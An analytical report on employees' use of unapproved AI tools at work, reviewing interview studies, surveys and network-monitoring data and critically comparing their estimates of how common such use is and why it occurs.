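Managers at the other 26 organizations described unapproved AI use among office workers, operational staff, developers and managers. One said "close to 80 or 90% of people" used AI this way. Another admitted using an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report. Staff mostly used the tools to draft, edit and summarize documents, and also to look up regulations and get help with code. ChatGPT was the most common tool.

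Employees often started using AI tools before their organization had a policy. At one organization, people were already using ChatGPT when it introduced its rules, and its manager said "the inertia of that has continued". Many organizations later provided an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. Managers thought this reduced the risk, but some staff kept using public tools as well.

Habit could explain this, as the word "inertia" suggests. The approved tools may also have been worse, since managers said unapproved use continued particularly where staff found that the approved tool had gaps in its capabilities or was hard to access. Evidence about employees who joined after Copilot arrived would help separate these explanations, because old habits at that workplace could not explain their use of ChatGPT. The published interview questions did not cover new employees.

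No manager reported unapproved agents. One said "It's just chat", and others were equally confident. But another described staff building their own systems for searching internal documents with a language model, "and us not knowing about it" until the builders wanted to share them. Managers might never learn of an agent that someone built only for personal use. Scoop's *As Agentic AI Adoption Climbs In Australia* reports a survey by the security company Rubrik in which only 22% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders claimed full visibility of the agents in their systems. Rubrik has a commercial interest in that finding, but it is still a reason to take the managers' answers to mean only that they knew of no unapproved agents.

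### Deadlines, budgets and enthusiastic executives

Managers consistently named productivity as a main reason for shadow AI. AI tools saved staff time when they had reports to write and deadlines to meet. Some organizations tolerated unapproved tools when an approved one was slow to arrive. One manager planned to "get rid of people's subscriptions" once Copilot was in place.

The wait could be much longer than an ordinary approval review. One manager worked in five-year planning cycles, and another said that four-year regulatory cycles could make an organization miss opportunities it had not anticipated early on. A utility that fixed a five-year plan in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would not start its next full plan until mid-2027. Organizations can often move money between budgets sooner than that, but cost was still an obstacle. Employees could use a public chatbot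 for little or nothing, while an approved tool, one manager said, "is going to cost money and that's the issue here".

The quality of approved tools mattered too. One manager said that when these tools couldn't handle staff's data, people would "look for their own solution". Old internal systems also made it hard to combine information. One manager mentioned databases from the 1980s, which might have made staff want an outside tool, but that manager's organization reported no shadow AI.

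Employees also used unapproved AI for reasons that had little to do with speed. Some took their executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment, as staff at Samsung may have done. Others tried AI features that vendors had switched on in approved software before anyone had assessed them. Training covered the handling of sensitive data but rarely mentioned unapproved AI. Providing a faster approved tool would not fix misleading signals from executives or unclear rules.

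The interviews therefore support the claim that slow or weak approved ways to use AI contribute to shadow AI. They can't show that this is the main cause, because a manager who wants money for Copilot has a reason to blame shadow AI on not having Copilot.

### Over 1,300 alerts in a month

Employees had put engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys into public AI tools. One organization's logs showed "a huge volume of documents being uploaded into ChatGPT". At another, staff breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. Managers attributed these incidents to a lack of awareness, not malice. Many employees did not know what counted as sensitive or which tools they were allowed to use.

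One organization's data loss prevention software recorded more than 1,300 events in a month. The software records an event whenever something matches one of its rules, so the total may include false alarms and repeated attempts by the same person. The study doesn't give the organization's size, so the rate per employee is unknown. It would be about 1.3 events per employee at an organization of 1,000 people and about 0.26 at one of 5,000.

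The manager who gave this figure also estimated that 80 or 90% of people used unapproved AI. If 4,000 of 5,000 employees did, each would have set off an alert about once every three months. Most of what they entered may have been harmless, or the software may have missed a lot. Another manager thought DLP worked only "to some extent".

DLP also misses problems that arise inside an approved tool, because no data has to leave the company. One manager gave the example of an AI analysis revealing "what someone else is getting paid" without breaking any access rule. This could happen if someone left a salary spreadsheet in a shared folder. Most employees would never come across it, but an assistant that searches every file they are allowed to open could find it in seconds.

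### Why most managers preferred not to block

Every organization blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on government advice. They could evidently block AI tools, so leaving ChatGPT available was usually a choice. Most organizations combined several of the following responses.

| Response | What organizations did | Managers' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Blocked public AI tools early, blocked selected ones, or waited until an approved tool was ready | Government advice in DeepSeek's case; little explanation for other tools |
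| Monitoring | Logged visits and uploads to AI services, then talked to the staff involved | Keeps use visible and shows which tools staff want |
| Warnings and limits | Showed warning screens or switched off risky features, such as agents | Steers staff without a ban |
| Exceptions | Allowed a use if somebody formally accepted the risk | Leaves room for judgment and experiments |
| Substitution | Provided Copilot or an internal tool, sometimes connected to the organization's own data | Staff without a tool will find one themselves |
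| Training | Required courses on AI and data sensitivity | Often more effective than technical restrictions |

Some managers cared about the order in which tools were approved and banned. One organization banned other tools only after introducing an approved one, and its manager still saw a need for exceptions. Monitoring could also lead managers to suggest a substitute. When staff said they preferred ChatGPT or Claude, one manager pointed out that they could turn on some of those models within Copilot.

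The most practical objection to blocking came from one manager, who warned that after a ban, staff might turn to their own devices, where the organization could neither see what they did nor talk to them about it. Others worried about stifling innovation, losing employees' trust or appearing dictatorial. Some thought banning generative AI was as unrealistic as banning pens or phones.

These are mostly predictions, since only a few organizations had blocked unapproved tools outright. One of them, the organization that reported no shadow AI, cut off public AI tools soon after ChatGPT became popular, before it had an approved alternative. This seems to contradict the claim that policies fail when the approved route is slower, because for a time the approved route there was to work without AI.

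However, its manager could report only what the organization could observe, which would not include use on personal phones. The early block may have stopped employees from forming a habit, or it may have moved their AI use elsewhere from the start. An anonymous staff survey would have helped show which happened.

The interviews also don't establish that approved tools reduce shadow AI use. One manager said that with a common tool, "they'll use shadow AI less". This is plausible, but the interviews contain no measurements of use before and after an approved tool arrived. They do show that providing one didn't end unapproved use.

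### Was this normalization of deviance?

Many managers played down the incidents because nothing terrible had followed. One called them "real benign stuff". The manager who reported the privacy breach said the organization had "not seen enough risk yet to pull that trigger", meaning impose a blanket ban or similarly drastic enforcement. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call this "risk normalisation", in which people come to accept repeated small breaches as routine.

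The managers' reasoning closely resembles that of the NASA engineers in Vaughan's account of Challenger, who took reassurance from each safe return. But normalization of deviance happens over time, and the researchers spoke to each organization only once, so they can't show that the managers used to be stricter. In organizations where AI use began before the policy, staff at first had no AI rule to break.

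Some managers had also thought carefully about what to tolerate. Allowing ChatGPT so that the security team can see who uses it is a deliberate decision, even if it turns out to be a poor one. Careful thought doesn't rule out normalization of deviance, since NASA's engineers also analyzed the damage to the seals before accepting it.

The managers' idea of harm is more worrying. One said of an incident that "there was no customer data, so nothing that would be compliance related". A drawing of a pumping station contains no customer data either, but it could help somebody plan an attack. The utility might never learn where the attacker got the drawing, so the absence of visible harm is little evidence that the risk from such a leak is low.

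The interviews therefore give good evidence of the reasoning behind normalization of deviance, but only suggest that standards slipped as a result. Researchers could test this by returning to the same organizations after a year or two and checking whether uploads that once led to a conversation with the employee still do.

### Weaker official tools in European governments

*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in government offices. The study draws on 31 interviews, held between March and November 2025, covering eight administrations, including the cities of Copenhagen and Helsinki, a German federal ministry and Italy's social security institute. The researchers asked project managers, policy officers and data scientists, among others, about their own use of AI and their employer's rules.

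Public servants often had to choose between a secure official tool and a more capable commercial one. A policy officer said the commercial tools had "a lot more functionality." Some administrations had no official tool, so employees relied on personal accounts. Rules on commercial tools were often missing or unclear, and new guidelines tended to lag behind what people were already doing.

The official tools were weaker partly because of their safeguards. Administrations were unsure how data protection law applied to generative AI, so many restricted the tools' features or allowed only public or non-sensitive data. These limits reduced the risk of a leak but made the tools less convenient, and some employees preferred commercial ones. This complicates the usual advice to provide a good alternative, because employees are drawn to personal accounts partly by the lack of restrictions.

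Users took account of the risks by mostly keeping to low-risk tasks and setting their own limits. This resembles the "shadow security" that Kirlappos and colleagues found among an earlier generation of office workers. The number of people using commercial tools was still unknown, though one data scientist said "we suspect" such use is very significant.

The two studies took place under different laws and mostly in different kinds of organization, which makes their agreement that tools were weak and rules came late somewhat more convincing. But they may share a bias. Mikalef and colleagues chose administrations that were actively adopting generative AI and interviewed people with experience of it, who are perhaps more likely than other employees to find official tools too limited.

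### What employees describe

*Governing Shadow Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Semionovas, 2026), a master's thesis at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, includes interviews with ten people from six organizations, both managers and ordinary users of AI. Managers often said that policies and approval processes were in place, but employees frequently said the same rules were unclear, hard to find or detached from their daily work.

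Ten interviews can't show how common this gap is, but it matters for the Australian study. A manager there might correctly describe an approved tool, a training course and a way to request exceptions, while an employee in the same organisation has heard of none of them. The approved route is even slower for that employee than the manager thinks, because the employee first has to find out that it exists.

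Employees may also use AI for more serious work than managers realize. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed written answers collected between December 2023 and January 2024 from 357 physicians who used AI. Those who described unapproved use mainly used ChatGPT, through personal accounts on private devices. One entered a patient's history and test results, with identifying details removed, and got a list of possible diagnoses. Another pasted complex radiology reports to produce letters that patients could understand, but didn't mention removing identifying details.

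The Australian managers described mostly drafting and research, and reported no safety-critical use. They may be right, since running a water network is very different from diagnosing a patient. But engineers' phones are as hard for a utility to observe as physicians' private devices are for a hospital, so a manager could easily miss it.

Petersson and colleagues conclude that physicians mainly turned to these tools because hospitals lacked approved ones that were accessible and integrated into their systems. This is partly an interpretation, because the survey did not ask whether employers had allowed the tools. The researchers classed the use as unauthorized because the tools had no medical certification and hospitals had not procured them. Some physicians used the tools because they were curious about what AI could do.

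A ban can also burden some employees more than others. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Generative AI made them more productive and less reliant on sighted colleagues, but they were also more vulnerable to its errors. Company policies sometimes prevented them from using it. A blind programmer who follows such a policy may have to ask a colleague to describe a diagram, which takes time and reduces the programmer's independence. A manager who judges an approved tool by how well it suits most of the staff could overlook this.

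CSIRO is now following up its interviews with a national survey, the *2026 Frontier AI adoption survey*, which adds sectors such as health, transport and banking. It asks how common shadow AI is, so it should provide some of the numbers the interviews lack. But like the interviews, it is aimed at senior leaders, and an organization whose staff use AI only on their own phones could still report no shadow AI.

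## Surveys of how many employees use unapproved AI

Surveys disagree widely on how many employees use unapproved AI. In 2025 the password-manager company 1Password found that 27% of 5,200 knowledge workers had used unapproved AI tools (Particle.news, *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*). That same year the security company UpGuard put the share of employees at 80% (TechIntelPro, *UpGuard Report*, 2025). The computer maker Lenovo gives a range that starts at a fifth.

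Much of the gap between the surveys' results comes from what each survey counted, which workers it covered, and whether its percentage refers to all employees or only to those who use AI.

### What each survey counted

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, used the strictest wording. It asked employees how often they had used AI "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Employees have to know of a rule and believe they broke it to report such use, so someone who has never seen the policy will probably answer "never".

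The news site Cybernews instead asked about AI tools that the employer had not approved. This is closer to the usual meaning of shadow AI but much broader. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 23% of respondents said their company had no official policy on such tools. At a company like that, nobody may have formally approved any AI tool, so everyone who uses a chatbot could answer yes without having broken a rule.

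The security company BlackFog (2026) also asked about tools the employer had not sanctioned, and 49% of respondents said they used them. In answer to another question, 34% said they used free versions of tools their company had approved, which is also shadow AI if the company approved only the paid version. The two groups may overlap, so the total share using shadow AI could be between 49% and 83%.

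*Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports on a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT outages. In it, 66% of respondents had used AI at work despite believing that company policy did not permit it. The 66% includes anyone who had done so even once, from an employee who tried a chatbot one time in 2023 to one who uses it every day.

Lenovo's figure is the hardest to interpret. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that the IT department has no control over how somewhere from a fifth to a third of employees use AI. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* gives the same range alongside two other results. In those, 22% said their employer provided no AI tools, and 31% of AI users said it provided no training. The range may come from those two figures. If so, it describes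 people whose employers provided no AI tools or no training, and some of those employers may not object to staff using ChatGPT.

| Sponsor | Respondents | When | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG and the University of Melbourne | 32,352 workers, among over 48,000 people in 47 countries | November 2024 to January 2025 | Using AI in ways that break policies or guidelines | 44% of employees who use AI |
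| Cybernews | 1,003 employed adults in the US | August 2025 | Using AI tools the employer has not approved | 59% of respondents |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees of organizations with more than 500 staff in the UK and US | November 2025 | Using AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% of respondents |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of organizations with at least 1,000 staff in 12 countries | December 2025 to January 2026 | Using AI outside the IT department's governance | One-fifth to one-third of workers |
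| PagerDuty | 1,250 office professionals outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US | April 2026 | Having used AI while believing that policy did not permit it | 66%, of either all respondents or AI users |

(The dates for the first survey come from the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, and the size of the Cybernews sample from MarketingProfs.)

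The surveys differ in their respondents as well as their questions. KPMG's sample included manual workers, and 23% of its workers were self-employed or business owners, who often set their own rules. In that sample, 27% never intentionally used AI at work, compared with 1% in Lenovo's sample, which was drawn from large employers a year later. A survey in which nearly everyone uses AI will find more unapproved use, even if each user is equally careful.

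### From a share of users to a share of workers

The best-known early figures come from Microsoft and LinkedIn, which surveyed 31,000 people in 2024. As Canale and Soulis report, 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of AI users brought their own tools. The share of all knowledge workers who brought their own tools was therefore:

0.75 × 0.78 = 0.585, or 58.5%

Quoting the 78% as a share of all knowledge workers overstates the correct figure, 58.5%, by a third. The 58.5% doesn't measure rule-breaking, because some employers allow personal tools and many had no rule at the time. If half of that group had permission, about 29% of knowledge workers were using tools without it.

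The same correction applies to KPMG's 44%, which is a share of employees who use AI. If 27% of workers never use it, the share of all workers who admit breaking a policy is 0.73 × 0.44, or 32%. The 44% also includes 13% who did so "rarely". Leaving them out gives 0.73 × 0.31, or 23% of all workers. The survey can therefore support any of these three figures, depending on whether the denominator includes non-users and whether rare violations count.

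Sources often omit the correction. *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), a brochure from KPMG's US arm, gives the 44% as a share "of employees", and Canale and Soulis quote it the same way.

Janke reports PagerDuty's 66% first as a share of office professionals and later as a share of workers who have used AI. The difference is small if nearly everyone in the sample has used AI. For example, if 90% have, 66% of users is about 59% of the whole sample.

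### The claim about 90% of companies

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), from Project NANDA at MIT, reported that workers from over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. The 90% figure soon became one of the most quoted on the subject.

Lichtenberg's *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (2025) correctly described the 90% as a share of companies. A day later, Allwork.Space's *90% Of Workers Are Now Using Chatbots* (2025) presented it as a share of workers. The confusion began in the original document by Challapally and colleagues, where a chart label reads "Employees who use LLMs regularly, 90%" (LLMs are the large language models behind chatbots). Elsewhere, the same document puts the share of knowledge workers who use AI tools personally at just over 40%.

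A share of companies can be far higher than a share of workers, because a company counts as soon as one person there says yes. Suppose a share *p* of workers use personal AI tools, and the researchers ask *k* randomly chosen people at each company. The expected share of companies with at least one user is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If researchers ask one person per company, they will find use at 90% of companies only if 90% of workers use the tools. If they ask three people per company, 54% of workers is enough, and if they ask ten, 21% is enough. Challapally and colleagues do not state how many people they asked at each company, so their 90% figure is compatible with almost any rate in the other surveys.

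The team interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, so the respondents were not typical workers either. The team acknowledges that organizations willing to discuss their AI projects may differ from those that decline. The printed interview questions include "Do you personally use GenAI tools like ChatGPT or Claude?" but none about whether the employer had approved the tools. They also don't cover the claim in Lichtenberg's headline that most of these workers hide their use from IT.

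Subtracting the 40% of companies with subscriptions from the 90% whose staff used personal tools doesn't give the share with shadow AI. Companies without subscriptions may let staff use free accounts, and staff at companies with subscriptions may still use other tools. If both percentages describe the same companies, at least 30% had a subscription and staff who used personal tools anyway, which is at least three quarters of the companies with subscriptions. This suggests that buying a tool seldom ends personal use, though it doesn't show whether such use fell.

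One of the interviews is more useful than the headline figure. A corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because the tool gave rigid summaries and she couldn't steer it. This fits the claim that people bypass approved tools that are worse, but her firm may not have objected to ChatGPT.

### Who answers, and how truthfully

Most of these numbers probably come from people who signed up to take online surveys. KPMG used panels from the survey company Dynata and matched each country's sample to its population by age, gender and region. The researchers also removed people who answered too fast or failed attention checks. But people who take online surveys are comfortable online and may be keener on chatbots than colleagues of the same age, and matching by age can't correct for this. The samples from emerging economies also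 had too many university graduates, who use AI more.

A probability sample would avoid much of this problem. Researchers draw names from a list that covers nearly everybody, such as a register of addresses, so that each person has a known chance of selection. They then follow up with people who don't reply. National statistical offices routinely do this for employment surveys. No published account of the surveys above describes such a sample.

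The sponsors are another reason for caution. BlackFog sells software that prevents unauthorized data transfers (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026), and KPMG advises companies on managing AI. Both benefit if employers are worried. But this can't explain why the results vary so much, since 1Password and UpGuard both sell security products and their surveys found 27% and 80%. A sponsor's interest probably influences which questions it asks and which result goes in the headline more than it influences how people answer.

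Surveys can understate or overstate unapproved use. Some respondents won't admit breaking a rule even in an anonymous survey, and KPMG warns that its figures may be too low for this reason. Others may say yes too readily. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of those who had used AI outside company policy said they had faced formal consequences, such as warnings or disciplinary action. If 66% of office professionals had used AI this way, then 32% of all office professionals at these large companies have had a formal warning or worse over AI, which is hard to believe. Some respondents may have counted a warning that popped up on their screen, and others may have clicked through the questions without much thought.

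Even moderate rates of false answers would move the estimate from KPMG's survey much further than sampling error could with 32,352 respondents. As a hypothetical example, if three in ten rule-breakers denied it and nobody confessed falsely, rule-breakers would make up 63% of AI users, or 46% of all workers. If instead every rule-breaker was honest but one in ten other AI users said yes by mistake, the true share would be 38% of AI users, or 28% of all workers.

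### Between a quarter and a half of office workers

The surveys that ask a fairly narrow question and report a percentage of a clearly defined group give similar results. KPMG's works out at 32% of all workers, and 1Password's is 27% of knowledge workers. Butler (2026) reports in *Shadow AI in government* that a newer survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools to lawyers and accountants, found that 34% of professionals admit using AI tools their organization has not approved. BlackFog's 49% covers only organizations with more than 500 staff in two countries where AI use is common.

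A reasonable estimate, therefore, is that between a quarter and a half of office workers have used AI at work in a way they know their employer hasn't approved. This range is based on a judgment about which surveys to trust and is not a statistical interval. Among all workers, including van drivers and shelf stackers, the share is probably near the bottom of that range or below it.

The higher figures are less reliable as measures of how many employees knowingly use unapproved AI. Cybernews's 59% includes people whose companies have no rule on AI use, and PagerDuty's 66% includes people who used unapproved AI even once. UpGuard's 80% is far above any other figure based on a clearly defined group. These figures could still be closer to the true rate of shadow AI if the term includes use that employees wrongly believe is allowed. In KPMG's survey, 56% of AI users had used AI tools at work without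 knowing whether it was allowed. Surveys can't measure how much of that use was unapproved, because the respondents don't know.

Network monitoring doesn't depend on what people admit. The security company Netskope found that 47% of people using generative AI at work used personal accounts, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026). But this is again a share of AI users rather than all employees, and some of those accounts may have been approved.

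It is also unclear whether shadow AI is growing. Thomson Reuters reported 34% in 2026 and 1Password reported 27% in 2025, but they surveyed different people and asked different questions. More employees use AI each year, which should raise the share using unapproved tools, but more employers also provide AI, which could lower it.

### Deadlines and missing tools

In BlackFog's survey, 60% of respondents agreed that unsanctioned tools are worth the security risks if they help people work faster or meet deadlines, and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight when the company provides no approved option. Of the survey results, these most directly support the claim that employees turn to shadow AI because approved routes are slow or missing.

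Surveys that ask employees whether it is acceptable to use an outside AI tool when there is no approved one are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure opinions rather than the causes of use. Someone can agree without ever having been in that position, and people tend to agree with statements that a survey puts to them. A better survey would ask users about the last time they used an unapproved tool, what the task was and what else they could have used.

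A lack of approved tools doesn't fully explain the use of unapproved ones. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools and 59% said they used unapproved ones, so at least 11% had approved tools and still used unapproved ones. The quality of the approved tools may explain this. Only 33% said these tools fully met their needs, but the Journal of Accountancy does not make clear whether that is 33% of all employees or of those with approved tools. If it is all employees, nearly two thirds of those with approved tools were satisfied, which would weaken this explanation. If it is only those with approved tools, two thirds were not satisfied, which would support it.

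Only 27% of government professionals reported using unsanctioned tools, compared with 34% of professionals overall. Butler blames long procurement cycles for much of the shadow AI in public agencies, but if slow approval were the main cause, government's rate should be above average. Government staff may use less AI of any kind, since KPMG found government among the sectors where the fewest employees use it. In that case, unsanctioned use could still be common among those who do use AI. Government staff may also be more careful with the public's data, or less willing to admit using unapproved tools.

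Habit has some support too. Among PagerDuty's respondents who use AI for their job, 89% had first adopted it outside work.

Pressure to keep up may also contribute. In KPMG's survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more careless or inappropriate AI use, but strain accounted for only about a tenth of the variation (a correlation of 0.31).

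In 2025, the software company ManageEngine asked employees what would help. According to APMdigest, 66% recommended clear policies that are fair and practical, 63% official tools relevant to their tasks, and 60% better education about the risks. These similar figures suggest that employees don't consider better tools more important than better policies.

### Executives, managers and secrecy

Senior people report the most unapproved use. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports that 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved tools, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals. A sample of 1,003 employees can't contain many executives, but even with only 50, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap. BlackFog found a similar pattern in attitudes, with 69% of presidents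 and top executives putting speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

Executives may break more rules because they have more to do, or because nobody is likely to discipline them. "Unapproved" is also harder to define for someone with the power to approve tools. A chief executive who starts using a new chatbot without a review might reasonably consider it approved. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that AI rules apply differently to leaders than to everyone else, and 78% of senior leaders agreed.

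Direct managers often know that their staff use unapproved AI. In the Cybernews survey, 59% of employees used unapproved tools, and 57% of those said their manager knew and supported it, which is 34% of all employees surveyed. BlackFog found that 21% thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was done on time. Staff may mistake a manager's support for the employer's approval. For these employees, a manager's instruction to use the approved route would matter more than making that route faster.

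Many people still keep quiet about using AI. Canale and Soulis cite the Melbourne study's finding that 61% of AI users had avoided revealing their use. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's survey, 52% were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. Their managers may still be supportive, since an employee can tell a manager about using AI but hide it from a client. These numbers also include people who hide their use of approved tools, so concealment is a poor measure of shadow AI.

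PagerDuty's respondents gave several reasons for hiding their AI use:

- 33% would do so to avoid scrutiny from managers or leadership;
- 30% because of restrictive policies or fear of what colleagues would think;
- 29% because they weren't sure that AI was allowed.

Another 29% would not hide it. The second reason combines fear of the rules with fear of colleagues. A company that relaxed its policy would help only the employees who fear the rules, and the survey can't show how many belong to each group.

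### Policies and training

Estimates of how many companies have an AI policy vary almost as much as estimates of shadow AI. In KPMG's survey, about two in five employees said their organization had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know. In PagerDuty's survey, 86% believed their company had formal policies. Both figures could be right, because PagerDuty surveyed large companies and did so more than a year later.

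Bans are rare. Six percent of KPMG's respondents reported a ban on generative AI, and 10% of Cybernews's said their company strictly prohibited unapproved tools. Another 16% of Cybernews's respondents said their company actively encouraged their use. A tool that a company encourages people to use is arguably not unapproved, which is another reason to treat the 59% as an upper estimate.

In Lenovo's survey, 51% of the employees who received AI training said it wasn't regular or ongoing, and 42% said it wasn't effective. KPMG found that 47% of employees had some training or education in AI. Of those, 63% used AI carelessly or inappropriately, compared with 46% of employees without training. The trained employees also used AI more often, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Training may make people overconfident, or AI enthusiasts may seek it out. "AI training"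 can also mean a university course in machine learning, which wouldn't teach employees their employer's rules about customer data.

KPMG's comparison of workplaces is the survey result that people most readily cite against bans. Breaking policy and related behavior, such as uploading company information to public tools, was most common where the employer had banned generative AI, at 67%. The rate was 56% where a policy guided AI use, 38% where employees weren't sure of the policy, and 33% where there was none. KPMG concludes that outright bans may be ineffective.

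The comparison can't show that, partly because any use of generative AI breaks the rules under a ban, while employees at a company with no policy have few rules to break. The rate would therefore be higher under a ban even if employees behaved the same way. Companies may also have introduced bans because they had caught staff misusing AI.

Another problem is that the percentages seem to cover only employees who use AI, which leaves out anyone who stopped because of the ban. For example, a company with 100 employees and no policy might have 70 AI users. If 33% of them report such behavior, that is about 23 people. At a company of the same size, a ban might cut the number of users to 30. If 67% of them report it, that is about 20 people, so the company with the ban has twice the rate but fewer people doing it.

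Some employees avoid AI because of the rules. In KPMG's survey, 27% of employees never used AI at work, and 14% of that group gave as a reason that AI tools were not approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all employees surveyed, a sizable share given that only 6% reported a ban. Some of the 4%, however, may have worked at companies that had not banned AI but had not approved any tools.

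## What network monitoring and breach records show

Unlike surveys, monitoring software doesn't depend on what employees know or admit. But it covers only the employer's laptops and networks, so it misses work done on a personal phone or home computer.

### How software counts AI use

Many published figures come from web traffic. The gateways and brokers that can block AI services can also count the people who visit them. Because the traffic is encrypted, the records show that somebody visited ChatGPT but not what they typed or whether they used a company or personal account. Employers can find that out by installing their own certificate on each laptop, which lets the gateway decrypt, inspect and re-encrypt the traffic. The gateway can still miss AI features inside approved software, because a request to an approved service may look much the same whether or not AI handles it. It also misses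 models that run on the laptop itself.

Other products work inside the browser, usually as an extension that the company installs. They can record the site, the account and the text an employee pastes, and they can list the other extensions an employee has added. Some of these extensions are AI tools that can read pages as the employee browses, so data can leave without anyone pasting it. These monitoring products miss desktop programs and any browser without the company's extension.

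A network gateway that decrypts traffic can read the prompts people type into a web page. LayerX, which sells browser monitoring, therefore goes too far when it argues that data loss prevention software on the network cannot inspect this text, though its claim holds for companies that only check where traffic is going.

DLP software produces a third kind of count, such as the 1,300 events a month at one of the Australian organizations. This count includes repeated attempts, and it rises when a company writes more rules, even if its staff's behavior doesn't change.

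Finally, a scan of the device can check for installed programs, settings and running processes. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, which found that 43% ran two or more AI coding environments and about half had at least one MCP server. Such scans are good at finding commercial products, but they don't show which ones the company approved and can easily miss a home-made script.

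### Personal accounts: a falling share of a growing number

The clearest trend comes from Netskope, which sells network security and data loss prevention software and publishes anonymized data about its customers' staff. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of AI users who used personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using accounts managed by their organization rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%.

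Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers almost the same period and finds much less change. Among people who used AI services on company devices, 67% did so through non-corporate accounts, slightly fewer than the year before. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, compiles the report from data supplied by almost a hundred contributors. The browser-security company Keep Aware was one of them, according to CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* (2026).

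| Source | What it sells | What it counted | Share on personal or other non-company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | Network security and DLP | AI users at its customers | 47%, down from 78% |
| Verizon | Telecoms and security services | People using AI on company devices | 67%, slightly down |
| LayerX | Browser monitoring | Visits to AI tools in 2025 | 71.6% |

The LayerX figure is a share of visits, so someone who opens ChatGPT 30 times a day counts far more than someone who opens it once a week. Akamai (2026) reported that nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security. Akamai has bought LayerX and used its data, so this isn't a separate source of evidence.

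The customers of all these companies are also unusual because they paid for monitoring. They probably have more rules and more company AI accounts than the average employer, and their staff may know that someone can check the logs.

In Netskope's data, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year as company licences spread, as one would expect if staff given an approved tool stop using their own. But Netskope also found that the number of AI users in the average organization tripled. At those rates, a company that started with 100 AI users would have gone from 78 people using personal accounts to 141, an increase of 81%.

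In that example, the share could fall without anyone giving up a personal account. If all 78 original users kept theirs, about a third of the newcomers (63 of 200) also used one. The fall would then come entirely from people who started using AI at work after their employer had bought it. This fits the prediction that habit keeps long-standing users on their personal accounts while newcomers choose the approved tool, though Netskope's totals can't show whether individuals switched.

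Other explanations are less encouraging. The share of organizations with real-time controls on data going to personal apps of all kinds rose from 70% to 77%, so some employees may have switched to using AI on their phones. Netskope may also have gained customers who were already stricter about AI. A company account counts after a single use, so staff who occasionally try a newly installed Copilot raise the managed share without changing much about how they work.

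Netskope interprets the growing group of people who use both managed and personal accounts as a sign that company tools still lack the convenience or features that staff want. Its own numbers only weakly support the idea that this problem is growing. The group more than doubled in a year because managed accounts did too. The share of people with a managed account who also used a personal one barely changed, going from 16% (4 of every 25) to 15% (9 of every 62).

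The European figures in Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* follow the same pattern and probably also come from Netskope. Use of personal accounts fell from 79% to 43% and use of managed accounts rose from 28% to 72%, while the share of people using both grew from 7% to 15%. Among people with managed accounts, the share who also used personal ones fell slightly, from 25% to 21%.

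At Netskope's customers, roughly five in six people with a company AI account did not use a personal one on monitored equipment. This is some of the better evidence that approved tools replace unapproved ones, but employers may have given accounts first to people who were inclined to follow the rules, and nobody knows what the five in six did on their phones.

#### How many employees is that?

In the average organization that Netskope monitors, 15% of users interact with AI apps in a given month. If 47% of them use personal accounts, then roughly 7% of all employees use AI through personal accounts. A year earlier, when a third as many people used AI apps, the share would have been about 4%.

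Verizon classes 45% of employees as regular AI users on company devices, up from 15%. If 67% of those use non-corporate accounts, that is 30% of all employees, more than four times the estimate from Netskope's data. Monitoring firms' estimates therefore differ about as much as survey estimates do, even though monitoring doesn't rely on people's memory.

Some of this must come from differences between the companies in the two datasets, and the definitions probably matter too. For example, an AI assistant that opens beside every web search could make someone a regular user in one dataset but not be counted in the other. In both datasets, however, more people were using personal accounts at the end of the period than at the start.

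Verizon's 45% figure covers AI use whether "authorized or not." LayerX's account of the same report leaves this out and presents the rise from 15% to 45% as a tripling of shadow AI. By that measure, an employee who uses only the company's own ChatGPT Enterprise account would count as a shadow AI user.

Unapproved AI browser extensions are also common. Verizon found them on the browsers of more than 15% of users at the average company, according to Security Point Break (2026). LayerX puts the share of users with any AI extension, approved or not, at about 21%.

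### Source code and other sensitive data

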